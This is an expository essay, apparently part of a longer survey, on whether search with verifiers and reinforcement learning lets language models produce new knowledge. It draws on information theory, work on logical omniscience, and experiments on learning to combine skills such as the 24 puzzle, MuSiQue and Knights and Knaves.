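Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, answers a similar argument about evolution, in which creationists compare it to a tornado assembling a 747 in a junkyard. Aaronson points out that a tornado could do this in principle, but the expected number of tornadoes needed would grow exponentially with the number of parts. Simulated evolution often finds good solutions in a number of steps that grows only polynomially. Literal support doesn't capture this difference, since it depends only on which outcomes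 are possible.

The reweighting argument is much stronger if its defender makes the more modest claim that the model favours the right steps as well as permitting them. Suppose that each of the 20 steps in the earlier example, which have a one-in-ten chance each, is one particular line of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. Random typing would produce the whole answer with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰, while the model produces it with probability 10⁻²⁰. In bits (logarithms to base 2), random typing leaves 6,644 to find and the model leaves 66, so the model accounts for 99% of the narrowing.

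Most of that 99% specifies spelling, grammar and notation, which a fluent wrong answer also needs. The other 66 bits separate the right answer from all the wrong ones the model could have written instead.

### Where the selection comes from

Picking out one option that has a one-in-ten chance takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Doing it 20 times takes about 66 bits, which is the path's surprisal of 46 nats in different units. The verifier's verdicts supply these bits. If a verifier accepts a proposal with probability p, each verdict carries on average

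−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

This is 1 bit when acceptance and rejection are equally likely, and much less when the verdict is easy to predict. The table applies the formula to the 20-step example and to a search that guesses at random for a secret ten-digit code.

| What the checker judges | Average number of tries | Bits per verdict | Bits in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 20 steps | 200 | 0.47 | 94 |
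| The whole 20-step answer | 10²⁰ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 68 |
| Each of ten digits | 100 | 0.47 | 47 |
| The whole ten-digit code | 10¹⁰ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 35 |

These figures are upper limits on the useful information, because some verdicts tell us nothing new, for example when a random guess repeats one that already failed. For the 20-step answer, both checkers supply the 66 bits needed for the selection. But a verdict on a whole answer carries hardly any information because it is almost always "no", while a verdict on a single step carries about half a bit.

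Drawing more samples can't replace the verifier's verdicts. Sunkaraneni and colleagues construct tasks in which every available action is sound except one, and the model picks among them uniformly at random. With 100 actions, 99% of the model's proposals are sound. But the proposals have the same distribution whichever action is bad, so a selector can't identify the bad action from them, however many are drawn. The selector needs another source of information, such as running the code or checking a proof.

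Sunkaraneni and colleagues also tested this on software repairs. They took a fixed set of candidate repairs written by Qwen3.6-27B. The set included a correct repair for 79.2% of the tasks. When the model choosing among the candidates could consult the software repository, the share of tasks solved rose from 67.0% to 69.6%. Since the candidates stayed the same, the gain came from the added information in the repository.

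### A ten-digit code and a proof checker

Suppose a language model proposes digits for a ten-digit vault code it has no information about. Finding the code takes about 10¹⁰ random tries if a checker judges only whole codes, but about 100 if it confirms each digit. Whoever runs the digit-by-digit search learns the code, which they didn't know before.

The second checker has revealed the code. If a ten-sided die replaced the language model, the search would still take about 100 tries. The model contributed only the ten possible digits, so the new knowledge came entirely from the checker.

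A checker for whole codes also determines which code is right, but it reveals it much more slowly. It could store the output of a one-way function instead of the code itself. Such a function is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. Someone could still find a ten-digit code by trying every possibility, but not a 40-digit one.

A proof checker is different because its rules are general. Lean's kernel can check proofs of theorems its programmers never thought of, whereas the code checker works for only one vault. Lean's verdicts also carry information, but Lean computes them by applying its rules to the proposed proof, without comparing it with a stored answer.

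This difference depends on proofs being harder to find than to check. Aaronson explains that a program can check a proof in time polynomial in the proof's length. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most a given length is NP-complete, like the knapsack problem, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. If one did exist, a computer could efficiently find any reasonably short proof, and having the rules would be much the same as having their short proofs.

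A search in Lean also needs a guide to which valid tactics are promising. A perfect guide for one theorem would resemble the digit checker, since anyone could extract the proof by trying tactics at each step until the guide accepted one. Such a guide must either store the proof or compute which tactics lead to one, so it supplies much of the mathematics. A learned guide is less complete, but it may contain knowledge from the people or stronger models that labelled its training data.

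### Facts and consequences

The vault's code and the result of a new experiment are contingent facts, meaning that they could have been different. A model without evidence about such a fact can write down every possible value, but rearranging its steps can't show which value is right. That information has to come from the verifier or the world.

A search can solve the 24 puzzle without new information about the world, because the solution follows from rules of arithmetic the model already has. D'Agostino (2013), in *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic*, describes deduction as informative but non-empirical.

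The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Information* (2014) gives an everyday example, credited to Johan van Benthem. A waiter brings an espresso and a soda to two customers and asks who ordered the soda. He can't work out the answer by thinking, because both arrangements fit everything he knows. Once one customer claims the soda, the waiter can give the espresso to the other without asking again.

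A consequence can be a contingent fact. In the *Back to Bedlam* example, Xu and colleagues' search combined pieces of two failed attempts and correctly identified the artist's record label. A search might also connect claims that the model learned from separate documents and reach a conclusion that no single document states. If one of those claims is false, the conclusion may be false even if every inference is valid. A formal proof avoids this problem because it shows only that the theorem follows from the axioms.

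Search can therefore produce new contingent facts only from outside information or from facts the model already represents. It is harder to say whether a reasoner gains anything new by working out a consequence.

### Consequences that are costly to derive

Recombining a model's own steps yields no new knowledge under one traditional theory, which defines a statement's information as the negative logarithm of its probability. Surprisal has the same formula, but here the probability concerns how the world might be rather than what a model might write. A logical truth holds however the world turns out, so it has a probability of 1 and carries zero bits. By this measure, a mathematical proof provides no information.

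D'Agostino and Floridi (2008) recount in *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* that the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called the view that deduction yields no new information a "scandal of deduction", because logic and mathematics would then have no point. He distinguished depth information, which deduction never increases, from surface information, which deduction increases only in certain inferences about individuals. Propositional logic, which deals with whole statements joined by words such as "and", "or" and "not", remained uninformative on his account, because a mechanical method can decide every case.

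D'Agostino and Floridi reply that the mechanical method is often useless in practice. The standard method is a truth table, which has a row for every combination of true and false among the basic statements, so 300 statements require 2³⁰⁰ rows, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Every known method takes exponential time in the worst case, and most researchers expect no efficient one exists. They argue that if nobody can feasibly extract a conclusion from the premises, it makes little sense to say the premises already gave us that information.

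D'Agostino and Floridi propose measuring how deep a deduction is. Suppose Ana will arrive if the train is running, she will also arrive if the bus is running, and at least one of them is running. It follows that Ana will arrive, but a reasoner who doesn't know which one is running has to consider two cases. If the train is running, she arrives. If it isn't, the bus must be, and she still arrives. D'Agostino and Floridi call each temporary assumption "virtual information" because the premises don't establish whether the train is running.

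This example has a depth of 1 because it needs one level of assumptions. A deduction with a depth of 2 needs assumptions within assumptions. D'Agostino and Floridi state that a program can decide whether a conclusion follows at depth k in time that grows no faster than n²ᵏ⁺², where n is the length of the input. Ignoring constant factors, an input of 1,000 symbols needs at most 10⁶ operations at depth 0, 10¹² at depth 1 and 10¹⁸ at depth 2. At a billion operations per second, that many operations would take a millisecond, 17 minutes and 32 years. These are upper limits, so some deductions will be much faster. But a reasoner could accept all the premises and still spend years without reaching a conclusion that follows from them.

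Standard logics of knowledge rule out such a reasoner. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, their axioms imply logical omniscience, meaning that a person knows every logical truth and every consequence of what they know. In these logics, anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic also knows every theorem that follows from them.

Aaronson discusses an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people can easily confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591, but would struggle to find the prime factors of 1,591. Both tasks involve the same fact, so it is hard to tell whether someone knows it by considering that fact alone. Aaronson suggests looking at which families of questions a person can answer in a reasonable time. People can know a fast method for multiplying without knowing one for factoring.

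The 24 puzzle has the same structure. A model may be able to confirm that 8 ÷ (3 − 8/3) equals 24 whenever it is shown the expression, yet produce it in only three of 10,000 attempts. By Aaronson's standard, such a model knows how to check this answer but not how to find it.

Aaronson doesn't claim to have solved the problem of logical omniscience. One difficulty is that a question belongs to many families of questions. People usually find it hard to decide whether a large number is composite, but anyone who notices that 432,150 ends in zero can answer at once. Another difficulty is that the theory describes how computing time grows with the size of a problem, so it doesn't determine how hard a single problem is. Perfect chess on an ordinary board might take about 10⁶⁰ steps, but because that number is fixed, it technically counts as efficient. The same difficulty arises when a search proves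 just one theorem.

### Information for an observer with limited computation

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define information for an observer who has a limited amount of computing time. The observer looks for a program P that gives the shortest description of some data X, counting both the length of the program and the average number of bits needed to specify the data with its help:

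length of P + average of log₂(1/P(X))

The program P must run within the time limit. The length of the best such program is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure the observer can learn. The second term measures what still looks random to the observer.

Computation can increase both quantities. For instance, a secure pseudorandom generator can expand a seed of 256 random bits into a sequence of a million bits. An observer with unlimited computation could work back to the seed, so for that observer the sequence still contains only 256 bits of information. To an observer with limited computation, it looks like almost a million random bits, with almost no structure to learn.

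Other computations do create structure. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a row of 64 binary cells after 48 updates under each of three simple update rules. The models quickly learned the first rule and made no progress on the second. On the third, they kept improving with more computation, and the estimated epiplexity was high. The rules are about equally simple and their updates took the same amount of computation, so neither a program's length nor its running time determines how much learnable structure it creates.

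This answers one version of the reweighting argument, that a search cannot create information because it only processes what the model, the verifier and the random draws already contain. That is true for an observer with unlimited computation, but the results of a search could contain structure that an observer with limited computation would not otherwise have found.

However, epiplexity doesn't measure how much new knowledge a particular proof contains. Finzi and colleagues apply it to whole datasets, and it doesn't measure truth, so a large collection of false proofs with complicated patterns could also score highly. They also warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure in a dataset will help with other tasks. Measuring what a search adds to a particular model would require calculating the epiplexity of the search's results given that model. They define this conditional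 measure but leave this use of it for later work.

### Is it only access?

A critic can accept all of this and reply that computation gives access to knowledge without creating any. D'Agostino and Floridi quote the philosopher Carl Hempel, who made a version of this reply. He held that a theorem may be "psychologically new" to us, but that objectively its content is only part of what the axioms already contain.

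The ordinary use of "know" partly supports the reply. If you remember a name after someone tells you its first letter, most people would say you knew the name all along. Aaronson mentions a four-year-old who understands that shuffling a stack of books won't make it taller. In a sense she already knows that the order of addition doesn't matter, although she couldn't follow the general statement.

The information count also gives the critic a good argument. With arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, anyone who has the model can compress a text with a surprisal of 66 bits into about nine bytes and later recover it exactly. The model can therefore reproduce the entire 20-step answer given only the right nine bytes, so it seems strange to say that the model lacked the answer.

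But someone has to find those nine bytes. A library of every possible book would hold the correct proof of every theorem, but finding the right book would take as much work as writing it, because a catalogue number that identifies the book would be about as long as the book. A base model is far better than this library because its codes for sensible texts are much shorter. Still, someone who starts without the 66-bit code has no practical way to guess it, and in this example the verifier makes finding it feasible.

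The philosopher Michael Dummett, whom D'Agostino and Floridi also quote, answers Hempel more generally. He writes that if accepting the axioms already meant knowing the theorems, mathematics would be "merely a matter of getting things down on paper".

The word "access" fits some cases much better than others. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, a hint of three bits is enough, and it is natural to say that the search retrieved something the model had. Qu proposes two measurements that help with less obvious cases: how often a model produces a complete solution, and how reliably it carries out each necessary skill in isolation. If both are high, the model already has a working solution. If the skills are reliable but complete solutions are very rare, the model has the parts but no dependable way to assemble them. "Access" is then a poor description, because the search assembles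 the solution.

Qu developed these measurements to predict the results of training, and they depend on having a good list of the necessary skills. A model can fail an isolated test of a skill and still use that skill in context. There is also no sharp boundary between retrieving an answer and assembling one.

This makes knowledge depend on computing power, since an answer that is out of reach on one machine may be within reach on a faster one, but the dependence can be weak. In the 20-step example, a machine a million times faster could find answers only six steps longer by sampling whole answers. Adding a good step verifier makes a far greater difference, which is a reason to treat sampling whole answers and searching step by step with a verifier as different abilities.

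### Combining, exploring and transforming

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an existing style or set of rules. Transformational creativity changes the rules so that previously impossible ideas become possible.

Chaining steps can clearly be combinational, because each step may be routine for the model even if it would almost never write the whole sequence. Splicing is an especially direct example.

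Formal proof search is also exploratory. The axioms and the rules for valid steps stay fixed, and the search is for a sequence of steps that nobody has tried. The solution to the 24 puzzle is a small example. Its first step, 8 ÷ 3, gives an awkward fraction but follows the same rules as every other first step.

Whether a search can be transformational depends on which rules it would have to change. It cannot change the model's vocabulary or its support, the set of texts to which the model gives nonzero probability. But people can express new ideas in existing symbols. Mathematicians defined imaginary numbers with words and notation they already had, and a model could in principle propose a definition like that as one of its steps.

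The verifier is often the greater obstacle. If the task is to find a number whose square is −1 and the verifier tests only real numbers, it will reject every candidate, including a definition of a new kind of number that would make the equation solvable. The search cannot gain reward by changing the rules the researcher set.

Lean is more flexible, because users can add definitions and prove theorems about them. A search could therefore introduce a useful new concept on the way to a proof. But only a proof of the given statement would earn credit, even if the search led to a more interesting question. The search also leaves the base model's weights unchanged, so a new concept doesn't make similar steps more likely on the next problem unless someone puts it in the prompt or trains the model on it.

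### The model, the verifier or the whole system

Even if a search produces knowledge, it isn't obvious what has that knowledge. There is a good case that the model does, because it wrote every step and, in the 20-step example, did 99% of the narrowing from random text. A teacher who only says "no, try again" doesn't usually get credit for a pupil's proof. But a pupil who finds a proof this way normally remembers it, whereas the search leaves the base model unchanged. Without the proof in its prompt, the model is as unlikely to succeed on its next attempt as it was before.

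The verifier is more plausibly the source of the new knowledge when its verdicts reveal the answer. A checker that confirms each digit of a vault's code plainly contains the code. A perfect verifier that can judge every token is similar, because a search could use it without the model's probabilities. The case for Lean alone is much weaker, because if tokens were chosen at random instead of by the model, finding one particular 20-token line would take about 10¹⁰⁰ tries.

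Aaronson's discussion of a different puzzle suggests a way to test these claims. Some philosophers have argued that a waterfall could count as playing chess, because one can label its physical states to match chess positions and moves. Aaronson replies that anyone using the waterfall to play chess would almost certainly have to work out the moves while translating its states into them, so the waterfall would contribute nothing. He concludes that calling two computations equivalent is meaningful only if the translation between them is too weak to solve the problem by itself.

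Search can be tested the same way, by replacing one part with something trivial and seeing how much harder the task becomes. With the digit checker, replacing the model with a die makes no difference, and the exhaustive program for the 24 puzzle doesn't need a model either. On the entropy inequalities described earlier, the search solved far fewer problems with random rankings, so the ranking accounted for part of its success.

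When neither the model nor the verifier can find the answer alone, the combined system has the best claim to knowing it. Only that system meets Aaronson's standard of answering questions in a reasonable time. People often rely on tools in a similar way. Someone who needs pencil and paper to multiply large numbers still knows how to multiply, and Aaronson asks why using pencil and paper should count as a person's own ability if using a computer would not.

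Solving one problem isn't enough for the system to meet Aaronson's standard, which concerns families of questions. The search budget is also part of the system, because the same model and verifier can succeed with many draws per step but fail with few.

Knowledge also usually requires a good reason to believe the answer, and the type of verifier affects whether a system provides one. A system that uses Lean returns a proof that anyone can recheck, but one that relies on a learned verifier may return only an answer and a high score, and the score could be wrong. Its answer could be new and correct, but nobody would know it was correct until someone checked it by other means.

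## What a model retains after training on what search found

Search does not change the base model's weights, but a researcher can then train the model on the solutions the search found. The researcher can test the trained model on new problems using ordinary sampling, without a verifier or search. If it solves more of them than it did before training, the model has retained some of the gain from the search.

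A higher score could reflect different kinds of learning. The model may use a familiar method more often or combine steps it rarely combined before. On problems close to the training set, it may also be repeating solutions it memorised.

### The loop of search and training

The model is usually trained on solutions that a search found to problems with known answers, keeping only those that pass the final check. The next search uses the trained model, and the loop repeats. If training on puzzles like the 24 puzzle raised the frequency of openings such as 8 ÷ 3 from one in a thousand to one in ten, the next search would need about ten draws to find one instead of a thousand. AlphaProof uses a similar loop when it trains on variants of a target problem.

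The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes an early example, rStar-Math. A small language model wrote solutions using Monte Carlo tree search, and each step contained an explanation and Python code that the system ran to check the step. The system then trained both the model and its process verifier on the verified solutions. After four rounds on 747,000 problems, the 7-billion-parameter version reached 90.0% on the MATH benchmark. This score doesn't separate what the trained model could do alone from what it could do with search, so it doesn't measure what the model retained.

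There are two main ways to train on found solutions. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in them, which amounts to teaching the model to copy. Reinforcement learning has the model attempt problems and makes the rewarded attempts more likely. A common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), draws a group of answers to each question and gives each one an advantage:

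advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Answers with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less so. If every answer in the group fails, all the rewards equal the average, so the model learns nothing from that question. With a success rate of 0.0003, as in the 24 puzzle, 99.8% of groups of eight contain no success. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore gets almost no signal from the problems where search could help most. Replacing the sampled answers with ones from a search could provide that signal.

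### Training on answers from a splicing search

Xu and colleagues tried this with their search, which splices attempts together and checks sub-goals. They trained two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. The models could query an offline copy of Wikipedia before answering. The search replaced only the sampling during training, where the known answers showed which attempts had succeeded. They compared it with plain GRPO, GRPO with Monte Carlo tree search, and Tree-GRPO, an existing method that draws its training samples from a tree.

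The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly on MuSiQue's validation set and on Bamboogle, a set of two-step questions from a different source. The last column gives the median time for one training step with the smaller model.

| Training | MuSiQue, 3B | Bamboogle, 3B | MuSiQue, 8B | Bamboogle, 8B | Seconds per step, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 4.01 | 24.0 | 6.58 | 22.4 | – |
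| GRPO | 2.11 | 16.8 | 5.59 | 20.0 | 64 |
| Tree-GRPO | 3.93 | 23.2 | 7.45 | 28.8 | 240 |
| GRPO with Monte Carlo tree search | 4.30 | 18.4 | 6.90 | 29.6 | 382 |
| GRPO with the splicing search | 9.08 | 30.4 | 10.74 | 35.5 | 309 |

Plain GRPO made both models worse. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of signal, since 93% of its groups on MuSiQue contained no success. With the splicing search, the smaller model's accuracy on MuSiQue more than doubled and the larger model's rose by about 60%, and both gains are at least five times their standard errors. The evidence from Bamboogle is weaker. The larger model's gain of 13.1 points is a little over twice its standard error, and the smaller model's gain of 6.4 points is about equal to its standard error.

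The splicing search took almost five times as long per step as plain GRPO. Extra computation alone probably doesn't explain the result, because Monte Carlo tree search took even longer and barely improved on the base model. But the timing comparison doesn't include plain GRPO with enough extra samples to take as long as the splicing search.

The models did retain something, but it may have been fairly simple. The smaller base model made 1.62 valid Wikipedia queries per question. Plain GRPO reduced that to 0.84, while training with the splicing search raised it to 2.31. A question that needs facts from several documents usually needs several queries, so part of the gain may come from a habit of looking things up more often. Xu and colleagues don't report how often the base models would have solved the same questions in many attempts, so the scores don't show whether the base models were unable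 to solve any of the newly solved questions.

A second experiment used Knights and Knaves, puzzles where the solver works out who always tells the truth and who always lies. Xu and colleagues first fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model on 1,000 worked examples, then trained it on 5,000 puzzles. GRPO and another reinforcement-learning method, MaxRL, produced little or no improvement on 1,300 validation puzzles, while accuracy kept rising with the splicing search. Removing the splicing operators reduced the gain. This suggests that the model learned from the splices, although the experiment covers only one small model and one kind of puzzle.

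### Rewarding the correct part of a failed answer

A process verifier can also guide training directly. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, use one only to find the first wrong step in a failed answer. The steps before it form the good prefix, and training rewards all or part of that prefix. Of 3,000 failed answers, 88% had at least one correct step, and on average the good prefix made up 34% of the solution.

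To test whether such prefixes were worth keeping, Liu and colleagues drew 32 answers to each of the 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, extracted the good prefixes from the wrong answers, and drew 32 continuations of each prefix. On eight problems, all 32 original answers had failed but at least one continuation succeeded. They conclude that the model often fails on hard problems because a valid line of reasoning goes off course. But the comparison is uneven, because continuing 32 prefixes 32 times each gives the model 1,024 more attempts at a problem. If the model solves a problem 0.3% of the time, 32 samples would all fail about 90% of the time, while 1,024 samples would include a correct answer about 95% of the time.

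Liu and colleagues prove that step-level checking can reduce the number of samples needed for training, much as it does for search. In a reasoning tree with H layers and few correct paths, learning from final answers alone takes at least about 2ᴴ/H samples, while learning with rewarded prefixes takes at most about H, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 20 layers, that is roughly 52,000 compared with 20. As with search, the result depends on a verifier that reliably finds the first error. They also report that, in practice, their method beat training on final answers alone, both when the model had one attempt and when it had many.

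### When the base model catches up

If training only makes a model's existing solutions more frequent, the base model should match the trained one given enough attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, using benchmarks in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models had learned by reinforcement from their own ordinary samples, without search.

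The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then moved ahead. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. As training went on, the success rate for single attempts rose, but the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. The models had therefore lost some of their rarer solutions during training.

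Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' lead. Yue and colleagues checked this by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, after they set aside one unclear case.

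Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what a trained model can reason about, and their evidence supports this for the training methods they tested. At every stage, those methods could reward only solutions that sampling had reached, so it isn't surprising that they mostly concentrated probability on such solutions. The benchmarks also mix many skills, and nobody controlled which combinations the models had already seen. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, can extend the range of problems it solves. Like a stronger model's answers, answers found by search are ones the model being trained would rarely have written unaided.

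### Teaching the parts and withholding the combination

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, controlled which skills a model had learned by teaching it individual functions, such as f and g, and withholding combinations such as f(g(x)). After reinforcement learning, the model could carry out combinations it had not seen. They also report that this ability transferred to a second task where the model had never practised combinations, provided it already had that task's component skills. Next-token training on the same data produced neither result. In a summary posted with the paper, they add that with many attempts the trained model's lead may shrink on easy problems but widens on hard ones, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found on ordinary benchmarks.

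*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used invented biographies, so the facts could not have been in any model's earlier training data. The two component skills were recalling facts learned in training and reading new facts in the prompt, and a combined question needs both. For example, the prompt might name a magazine's new chief editor and ask for the job of that editor's business partner, which the model has to recall from training.

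A 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned both skills separately correctly answered between 24% and 35% of the questions that combined them, depending on how unfamiliar the questions were. Reinforcement learning on 12,800 combined questions nearly doubled those scores. Models that had learned only one of the skills did not generalise well after the same training.

Cheng and colleagues then compared the models before and after reinforcement learning with up to 512 attempts per question. The gap never closed for the model with both skills. They infer that training created a new ability rather than only reweighting existing ones, but 512 attempts are too few to support that inference. A model with a 0.1% success rate on a question would fail all 512 attempts about 60% of the time, and training that raised the rate to 90% would still be reweighting in the literal sense. The gap does show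 that some answers moved into the model's effective support for a budget of 512 samples.

Before reinforcement learning, the first mistake typically came 18.5% of the way along the chain of facts, and 86% of the mistakes involved facts in the prompt. Afterwards, the first mistake typically came 71.8% of the way along, and 70% of the mistakes involved facts the model had to remember. Apparently, the model had become much better at moving between the prompt and its memory, and now failed mainly because it couldn't recall a fact.

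*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) reports a different result with arithmetic in an unfamiliar notation. Some problems ask for the result of a series of operations, and others ask for the starting number. These problems are also combined into chains, where the answer to each part feeds into the next. A 1.5-billion-parameter model first learned the single problems by supervised fine-tuning, then practised chains of three to five parts with reinforcement learning, but did not improve at all. When the fine-tuning had also included chains of two parts, the same reinforcement learning produced large gains on the longer chains.

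A similar limit applied to solution methods. A model that had learned to work both forwards and backwards came to use the right method for each problem, and its accuracy on harder problems rose from 47% to 96%. Models that had learned only one of the methods finished at about 51% and 58%, and never learned the other.

### What could explain the conflict

Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge the tension with Yuan's result. The two studies' designs differ in several ways, and both differ from that of *OMEGA* (2025), a mathematics benchmark on which combinations rarely emerged.

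| Study | Combined examples before reinforcement learning | Problems used in reinforcement learning | Result on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | None | Combined | Gains, with transfer to another task |
| Cheng and colleagues | None | Combined | Gains if the model had both component skills |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | None | Combined, three to five parts | No gain |
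| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Two-part chains | Combined, three to five parts | Large gains |
| *OMEGA* | None added | Single skills only | Little gain in almost all cases |

The *OMEGA* result is the easiest to reconcile with the others. Its models often scored above 69% on each skill alone, but their training never included a problem that needed both skills, so they were never rewarded for combining them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise reports that practice on single skills may not be enough for combined tasks, although practice on combined tasks carries over to the single skills.

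Krishnamurthy and colleagues got a negative result even though their model did practise combined problems, probably because it never solved one. Suppose a model that has only seen single problems passes an answer correctly from one part to the next a tenth of the time, and makes no other mistakes. A group of eight attempts would then include at least one success 57% of the time for a two-part chain, 7.7% for three parts, and 0.08% for five. Reinforcement learning that began with two-part chains might have worked, while the same method starting with longer ones had almost nothing to reward. Cheng and colleagues' model, by contrast, was already answering about a quarter of the hardest combined questions.

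Qu tested this explanation more directly. The task has two operations on five-digit strings: F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit. Each problem asks for a sequence of two to four operations that includes both F and G. Qu gave three small models different amounts of preparation, then applied the same reinforcement learning to each. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of 150 held-out problems the model solved within 64 attempts before reinforcement learning, followed by its single-attempt success rate afterward.

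| Preparation | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 100 combined examples | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 3.3 → 17.2 | 2.0 → 23.4 | 9.3 → 39.9 |
| F and G | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 18.0 → 45.2 | 63.3 → 97.9 | 7.3 → 31.1 |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 89.3 → 98.8 | 98.7 → 98.9 | 53.3 → 86.8 |

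The rate of complete solutions, one of the two measurements Qu proposed, predicted the gains well. All nine models that had solved at least one held-out problem improved, and eight of the nine that had solved none did not. The exception was Gemma after training on F and G. Qu later found that, in 64 attempts at each of the 2,000 problems used in reinforcement learning, it had solved six problems at least once. If it solved each of the six only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000 attempts, yet training raised the rate on fresh problems to nearly one in two.

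Reliability on the component skills predicted improvement less well. The models that had learned both F and G performed both almost perfectly, but two of them gained nothing from reinforcement learning. Three others improved despite failing almost every isolated test of G, which they had seen only inside combined examples. A rule that predicted improvement whenever a model passed both isolated tests would have been right for 13 of the 18 models, compared with 17 for the rule based on complete solutions. Qu accepts that the experiments don't show that measuring component skills adds any predictive power.

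In Cheng and colleagues' task, however, an initial supply of successes was not enough. They fine-tuned some models on a small share of the combined questions, which brought them to about the same starting score as the model with both component skills. Reinforcement learning then barely improved these models' scores. The difference may lie in what the components are. A model can learn an operation like G from a few hundred combined examples, but rewarding correct answers is a poor way to teach it many facts or how to retrieve them.

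If training is limited by a lack of complete successes, search can help by supplying a few when sampling supplies none. In Qu's experiments, 100 combined examples written by a program were enough to start improvement in two models that had otherwise shown none. Xu and colleagues' search may have helped in the same way on MuSiQue, where nearly all the groups had failed.

### Telling memorised solutions from learned composition

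Suppose a search solves the 24 puzzle for 3, 3, 8 and 8, and the model trains on the solution, 8 ÷ (3 − 8/3). The model can later repeat that answer from memory. A better test is to give it 1, 3, 4 and 6, for which 6 ÷ (1 − 3/4) has the same structure. If the model has trained on many puzzles with that structure, solving this one may show only that it learned a template, so a stricter test uses puzzles whose solutions have a structure left out of training.

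In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, someone who tested only familiar chains of relations would have concluded that a model fine-tuned directly on combined questions had mastered the task. That model scored 90% when the chain was familiar and only the people were new, but 76% on new chains of familiar relations and 18% when a chain included a relation that had never appeared in any training question. The model that had learned only the component skills scored higher on that last group, at 24%.

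The training method also affects the result. Cheng and colleagues started from the model with both component skills and trained it further on the same combined questions, using either fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning scored best on familiar chains, but reinforcement learning scored more than twice as high on unfamiliar relations. If a loop only fine-tunes on the solutions search finds, the model may therefore retain less of what the search did than its scores on similar problems suggest.

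Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a version of the 24 puzzle in which the target and the numbers vary. They removed from the training data all puzzles built on the pattern A/B + C or any four-number extension of it. Before training, the base model sometimes wrote these patterns, but they very rarely solved the puzzle, even with 512 times as many samples as in training. After reinforcement learning on the other puzzles, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used the withheld patterns correctly, beginning with the three-number one. Because a puzzle can have several solutions, the model may have earned rewards for using a withheld pattern on puzzles built from other patterns, unless the researchers excluded those cases too.

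After training on puzzles with three and four numbers, a model of the same size solved 68% of five-number puzzles and 41% of six-number puzzles within 32 attempts. Park and colleagues point out that longer problems may require only more repetitions of a familiar procedure, so success on them doesn't by itself demonstrate new combinations. Accuracy also varied widely with structure among expressions of the same length. The trained model was right 88% of the time when it wrote a four-number expression that divides one pair by another, but only 61% of the time when the expression divides a single number by a combination of the other three. The solution to the 24 puzzle belongs to this harder group, because the model has to write the division before it has worked out what to divide by.

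Transfer to another task is harder to explain by memorization. Yuan and colleagues' result is the clearest example here, because the second task's combinations never appeared during reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues' gains on Bamboogle are a milder form of transfer, since both datasets require the model to look up and connect facts.

None of these experiments trains a model on search results and then tests it on combinations withheld from both the training and the search. Such an experiment would also need many samples from the base model on the test problems, to establish how rarely it solved them before the training. A comparison model should be trained for the same time on solutions that ordinary sampling found, because otherwise any gain might come from the extra training.
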